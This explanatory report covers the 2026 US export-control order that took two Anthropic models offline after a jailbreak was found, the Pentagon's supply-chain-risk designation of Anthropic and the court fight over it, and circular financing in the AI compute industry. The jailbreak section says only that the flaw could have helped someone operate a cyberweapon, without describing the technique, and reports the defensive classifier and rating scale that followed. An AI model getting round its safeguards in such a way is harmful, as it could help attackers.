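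Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the jailbreak could have helped someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. Its later tests supported this. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the tests.

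At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

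The cloud providers then revoked access at Anthropic's request. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the status notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models kept working. The State of AI reported that Microsoft's services lost the two models in the same way, with work in progress failing with errors and new requests going to a weaker model. Anthropic later promised to restore the models on Google Cloud, so they had been withdrawn there too.

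Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. AWS had its own copy of the weights and ran them on its own machines, but Commerce apparently didn't need to order AWS to do anything.

The order affected far more people than it named, and no contract or spending commitment protected customers from it. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, pointed out that the US government had meant to stop cyberattacks but had taken a tool away from the people who defend against them.

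### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use the models again, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and a developer found it working on Bedrock that day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), so the delay for cloud customers was short.

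In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless programming requests than before, so the extra safety inconveniences ordinary customers.

The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its compute for government research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on such a scale because, if Anthropic described it correctly, weaker models could do the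 same.

### Was using Claude an export?

Commerce had used export controls on AI mainly to restrict chips. Rozenshtein calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order was an "is informed" letter. BIS, Commerce's export control agency, can use these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing them or asking for comments first.

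Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several doubts about whether this was legal. Under BIS's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology. A Claude user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service that its rules didn't cover.

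Commerce could reply that a user can extract some of the technology anyway. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and that this possibility doesn't lead BIS to treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

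The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from every country. A litigant challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, though he agreed that remote use of a model might not be an export. He wanted Congress to write clear rules if the government was going to switch frontier models on and off.

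R Street argues that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, because officials can track machines by serial number but can't track software that way. The June order is a partial counterexample. It worked within hours because a few large companies held all the known copies of the weights and obeyed. It would not have worked on a model whose weights anyone could download.

The government now has a more regular way to influence releases, although little about it is public. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to what officials call a voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, says the framework is voluntary in name only and that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner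 (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that follows it can still share models with foreign governments. A cloud provider planning to sell a new model on its release day would also want answers to these questions.

### The Pentagon designation

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company dropped all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department wouldn't accept those two bans.

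On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

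The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the defence code concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, concerns any person who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. A brief by Anthropic (2026) shows that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

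| Date in 2026 | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court suspends it | – |
| 8 April | – | D.C. Circuit declines to suspend it |
| Early June | – | Defense Department refuses to reconsider |
| 27 August | California court strikes it down | – |
| 25 September | – | D.C. Circuit upholds it, 2–1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
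| 18 November | – | Government opposes a rehearing |

The California judge found that Anthropic's open enforcement of its contract terms didn't make it an adversary, and that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, read the other law more broadly. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" refer to hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced terms officials disliked.

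The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude once it was in use. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court's majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Under that reasoning, having a cloud provider run a model out of the developer's reach doesn't remove this kind of risk.

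The ban is still in force. The government argues that the case raises no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

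### What cloud customers may still use

The designation applies only to defence work, so a retailer using Claude on Azure, for example, has no reason to stop. AWS, Microsoft and Google kept selling Claude to ordinary businesses, and all three added new Claude services after March.

A defence contractor has more to check, because the purchasing rule forbids it to use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract" and lawyers disagree about how far that extends. The rule clearly covers using Claude to write code for a missile system, but it is unclear whether it covers an accounting program that uses Claude and is shared by the contractor's defence staff and everyone else. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* advises contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses before they certify anything.

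That search takes longer when a model is sold on several clouds. A contractor can block Claude in its own AWS account, but its payroll supplier may be using Claude through Google Cloud, and the contractor would see only the supplier's bill. Some contractors may remove everything connected with Anthropic to be safe.

Other parts of government can still buy Claude. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that security teams in the US public sector could apply to use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of AWS that US citizens operate for government customers and sensitive work. Approved customers can use Mythos there with data covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology.

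A state health agency can therefore search its systems for flaws with a model that an army office must not use. This is legally consistent because the surviving designation covers defence procurement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in April that the court in California had blocked plans for a broader government ban. But access to GovCloud doesn't exempt anyone from the Pentagon's ban.

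### Did more clouds weaken the government's power?

Selling through three clouds did little to protect Anthropic from either intervention. In June the government needed to persuade only Anthropic, which could withdraw the model from all three. The Pentagon's ban applies wherever a contractor buys the product, so contractors can't avoid it by using another seller.

Selling through several clouds also gave the government more companies to pressure. If Anthropic had refused to obey in June, Commerce could have tried sending similar letters to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three are American and would have had little reason to risk penalties over another company's model. Partners can also provide information. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the order, even though Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude.

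The D.C. Circuit's ruling might also apply to the cloud providers. National Law Review warns that the government could use the ruling against any software service whose owner can cut off access or send updates. The owners of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud can do both.

Selling through several clouds probably helped Anthropic withstand the Pentagon's ban financially. It was already earning almost half its revenue through them, mostly from customers with no defence work, and its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the ban. That gave it the means to keep its two restrictions and fight in court. But the judge in California set the legal limits on the government, and a developer selling through one cloud could have brought the same case.

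Selling a model through more clouds would weaken the US government's power over it only if one of those clouds lay outside US jurisdiction and could keep running its copy without the developer's help. Such a cloud could have kept Fable 5 available to European hospitals and banks in June, but it could also have kept the model running if Amazon's researchers had found something truly dangerous.

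## What happens if suppliers finance their customers and demand falls short?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and some of the money comes from the companies that sell them the compute. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. The investment can fund a young company until revenue from ordinary customers covers its costs. If those customers don't come, the supplier loses a buyer and its investment at the same time.

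### Following the money through one deal

In a November 2025 deal, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia systems (Anthropic, 2025).

The investors pay Anthropic for shares. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia and installs them. Anthropic then runs Claude on the chips and pays Microsoft for the capacity.

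The investors record their Anthropic shares as an asset, not an expense, and Anthropic doesn't count the investment as revenue. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers the chips. Microsoft books revenue as it provides the cloud service, and spreads the cost of the chips over the years it uses them.

Suppose the investors pay the full $15 billion and Microsoft spends $18 billion on Nvidia equipment for this contract (the $18 billion is an invented figure). Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), so supplying the equipment costs Nvidia about $4.5 billion. The table leaves out electricity, staff and tax.

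| | Outside customers cover the rest | No outside customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays Microsoft | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Microsoft's cash, after its investment and the chips | +$7 billion | −$8 billion |
| Nvidia's cash, after its investment and supply costs | +$3.5 billion | +$3.5 billion |
| Revenue that Microsoft and Nvidia report | $48 billion | $33 billion |

With no outside customers, the two suppliers still report $33 billion of revenue. Anthropic owes Microsoft another $15 billion that it can't pay, and Microsoft is left with used chips and Anthropic shares of little value. Nvidia's shares in Anthropic lose their value too, but Microsoft has already paid Nvidia for the chips. Nvidia would be worse off if it had also promised to cover its customers' debts, as it now has in several other deals.

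### What the chip makers announced and what they did

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Four months later, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the sum was "never a commitment" (*OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round. Nvidia's quarterly report (2026) lists $42.4 billion of share purchases in the six months to 26 July, which is enough to include the OpenAI investment, but the cash-flow statement doesn't name the companies whose shares it bought.

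Then, in August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed part of the cost of a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and it will house almost only Nvidia equipment. According to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that maps these deals, press reports in July had described $600 billion of financing. The signed guarantee is limited to $105 billion.

Nvidia's risk under the guarantee starts small, rises as more buildings open, then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers each of the nine buildings only once it is ready for use, and that the first should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia says it has not yet had to pay on any of its guarantees.

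In an October 2025 deal, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in portions, as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The first portion depends on the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026.

Warrants work like a discount. If a customer pays $100 for chips and gets warrants worth $20, the chips cost $80, and accounting rules generally require the supplier to subtract the $20 from its revenue. Nvidia doesn't subtract anything from its reported chip sales when it buys shares in OpenAI, so AMD's warrant deal is less likely than Nvidia's investment to make sales look stronger than they are.

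Broadcom has guaranteed debt for Anthropic's benefit. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion and bought Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. If that company can't repay its lenders, Broadcom owes them up to $29 billion. Broadcom's stock market filing describes the beneficiary only as "a customer", but its press release about the financing names Anthropic.

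Nvidia has also supported neoclouds. It bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave and promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, through April 2032. Nvidia is an investor in, supplier to and customer of the Australian company Firmus, according to CNA's *Who's paying whom?*, and Nvidia's contract for a Firmus data centre in Indonesia is worth up to $30 billion over six years. Firmus abandoned its plans for a stock market listing in October 2026.

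By late October, Nvidia had given guarantees of up to $118 billion, nearly all of it for Ohio, and made another $32 billion of conditional commitments to neoclouds. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that these commitments take effect only if the neocloud finds its own financing and gets the machines working. Kress, the interim chief executive, said a partner that misses its deadlines can lose its guarantee. These conditions protect Nvidia, but a neocloud could lose Nvidia's support when a project is late, which is when its lenders might need that support most.

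### The telecom comparison

In the late 1990s, Cisco and other equipment makers lent internet and telecom companies money to buy their products. Foroohar writes in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* that many of these customers ordered more than they needed. When growth slowed, they couldn't repay Cisco, which cut back its lending, and orders fell further. She fears the same cycle at Nvidia. She puts its support for its customers at just under $700 billion, compared with $1.3 billion at Cisco in March 2001.

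That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The Cisco figure covers only one kind of financing, and the $700 billion is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's disclosures. Nvidia's shares in other companies ($109.7 billion), guarantees ($118 billion), neocloud commitments ($32 billion), and cloud and data centre leases ($102 billion) total about $362 billion, even if none overlap. Nvidia says the leases are for its own research. Including its $390 billion of orders for memory and other parts would bring the total to about $750 billion, but that money goes to suppliers.

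The cycle is a more serious concern because Nvidia could cut its support just as customers lose other sources of money. Kress has said Nvidia's own suppliers come first. Foroohar says this kind of lending makes booms and busts larger but rarely causes a full financial crisis.

### Why a supplier might reasonably invest

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a study of these links in October 2026. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) reports that they found two sensible reasons for the deals: a supplier may understand a customer's technology better than an outside investor does, and the customer can secure scarce equipment.

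One study identified 972 investments between AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Investments between companies that also did business with each other made up 46.4% of the total value. This doesn't mean that 46.4% of the money came back as orders, because the study counts the whole funding round even if the supplier provided only a small part of it.

Defenders also point out that the equipment keeps some value if a customer fails. That is a good argument while compute is scarce, because if OpenAI gave up a data centre today, another developer would probably take it quickly.

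The argument is weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, because many owners would try to sell their chips at the same time. Chip makers sometimes guarantee a resale price to help customers borrow. Suppose a supplier guarantees that chips bought for $100 will be worth $50 after three years, and the customer then defaults. If the chips sell for $45, the supplier pays $5. If a glut pushes the price down to $20, the supplier pays $30 and is probably also selling fewer new chips.

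Chips also lose value faster than telecom cables did. Some fibre installed in the 1990s sat unused for years and then became valuable. AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), so a chip that sits idle for three years has lost much of its value.

### What central banks have found

Concern has grown quickly. In November 2025, the US Federal Reserve reported that the market participants it consulted thought a fall in enthusiasm for AI could cause "large losses in private and public markets" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A year later, 87% of those surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) notes that there were only 23 respondents, so 87% is 20 people, some of whom were worried about cyberattacks, not finance.

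The Fed's November 2026 report found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It also found more than $3 trillion of obligations that seven companies don't record as debt. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* lists the companies as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

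Much of the $3 trillion is unrelated to circular financing. It includes energy contracts and leases on data centres that the companies may well need. The total is also a maximum, and it counts future payments at face value. At 5% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today, so the total isn't directly comparable with debt.

Fed governor Michael Barr gave a narrower figure in a speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). He said cloud companies and chip makers had invested over $100 billion in model developers and cloud start-ups. This was a small part of the investors' balance sheets but "critical for the smaller firms receiving the investments".

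Barr was less worried about direct losses, because the boom still involved limited debt. He was more concerned that hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell them all at once. He also said the boom might continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

The Fed concluded that, because of the links between companies, the largest firms might absorb the losses and protect everyone else, or they might be much more exposed than their balance sheets suggest (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Both could be true, since a company that absorbs a loss has to be exposed to it. Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and utilities, but that includes safe loans to very profitable companies.

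The International Monetary Fund has also warned about the risk of circular financing, and the Reserve Bank of Australia has warned of "pockets" of riskier companies that rely on money from chip makers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, put banks' direct exposure to private lenders at about $220 billion. Some of those lenders finance data centres, but the figure covers lending to every industry.

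### Has outside demand appeared?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, more than Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest in the November 2025 deal. Some of that revenue came from customers that are also suppliers, including Microsoft.

OpenAI also gets most of its revenue from outsiders, but in 2025 it had costs of $34 billion and revenue of only $13.07 billion, according to accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. About 9% of the revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, and about half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. Investors therefore paid for much of the compute that OpenAI's customers used.

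OpenAI has grown since, though by less than many people believed. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had suggested. Axios reported that the higher figure, about $70 billion, included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do. So the correction doesn't mean that OpenAI lost customers.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough limit on how much of its revenue could have been funded by its own investments. In the six months to July 2026, it spent the equivalent of 24% of its revenue on shares in other companies, up from about 1% a year earlier. Even if all of that money had been spent on Nvidia chips, about three-quarters of its revenue would have come from elsewhere. But some of that remaining revenue came from cloud companies buying chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, so it also depends on whether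 those developers can pay.

Nvidia's profits also depend on its customers' success through the shares it owns. In those six months, it recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares, about 17% of its profit before tax. If AI companies lost value, Nvidia would report losses on its shareholdings while also selling fewer chips.

The large clouds are in a stronger position than the telecom companies were. They paid for most of their construction from cash flow and so borrowed less, at least until 2026, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed report. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter to October. Sales to Nvidia's other data centre customers, including neoclouds, were $47.5 billion and had almost tripled in a year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia's sales are therefore growing fastest in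 the group that contains the customers most dependent on credit.

The clouds' future sales depend heavily on two developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised at least $295 billion to Azure and $248 billion to AWS, although they have already spent some of it. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google includes Anthropic's orders in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars without naming the customer. An investor who sees that total rise can't tell how much of it would remain if one developer failed.

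So far the evidence on demand favours the defenders. The critics have a stronger case about the future, because the developers' commitments depend on revenue continuing to rise quickly. Anthropic's total commitments, about $900 billion, equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Demand wouldn't have to collapse to cause trouble, because the payments due within a year already equal about a year's revenue.

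### Who would own the chips after a failure

The smaller clouds would probably fail first. CoreWeave has about $35 billion of debt on expensive terms, and Barr said borrowing had become much more costly for weaker companies. If a smaller cloud defaulted, its lenders would want to sell its data centres, and in a downturn the buyers with the most cash would probably include Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Developers would then have fewer independent suppliers when they needed cheaper compute.

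Nvidia has a reason to keep neoclouds from failing. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum calls them Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" because they are unlikely to design their own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. But if Nvidia rescued them, they would depend on it even more.

If a developer failed, one of its investors could buy its model weights and hire its staff. Microsoft could continue much of OpenAI's work under its existing licence, without buying the company. Competition authorities sometimes allow a purchase they would otherwise block if the company being bought would close without it. The market might then have one fewer independent developer and a stronger cloud provider.

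A failure could also help newcomers if lenders sell the used chips cheaply in small lots, because start-ups could then train models they can't afford to train now. But a data centre is worth more sold whole with its power contract, and few start-ups could pay for one.

### Figures to watch

| Figure | Latest value | What would suggest growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share purchases compared with its revenue | 24% in the six months to July 2026 | A further rise, especially if sales slow |
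| Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds | $32 billion in October 2026, down from $36 billion in July | A rise while neoclouds struggle to borrow elsewhere |
| Unpaid bills from Nvidia's customers | $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January | Bills growing faster than sales |
| OpenAI's revenue from Microsoft and SoftBank | About 9% in 2025 | A larger share from investors |
| Anthropic's firm customer orders | $10.8 billion in June 2026 | Orders growing more slowly than its purchase commitments |
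| Advanced computing's share of new investment-grade corporate debt, excluding financial companies | About 31% in 2026, up from under 6% in 2023 | A further rise while developers' revenue slows |

Nvidia also plans to bring in outside money. In August 2026 it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though the companies still had to sign final agreements. If these investors accept the risk of customers failing, Nvidia will be less exposed and the financing less circular. If Nvidia guarantees the loans instead, it will keep most of the risk.
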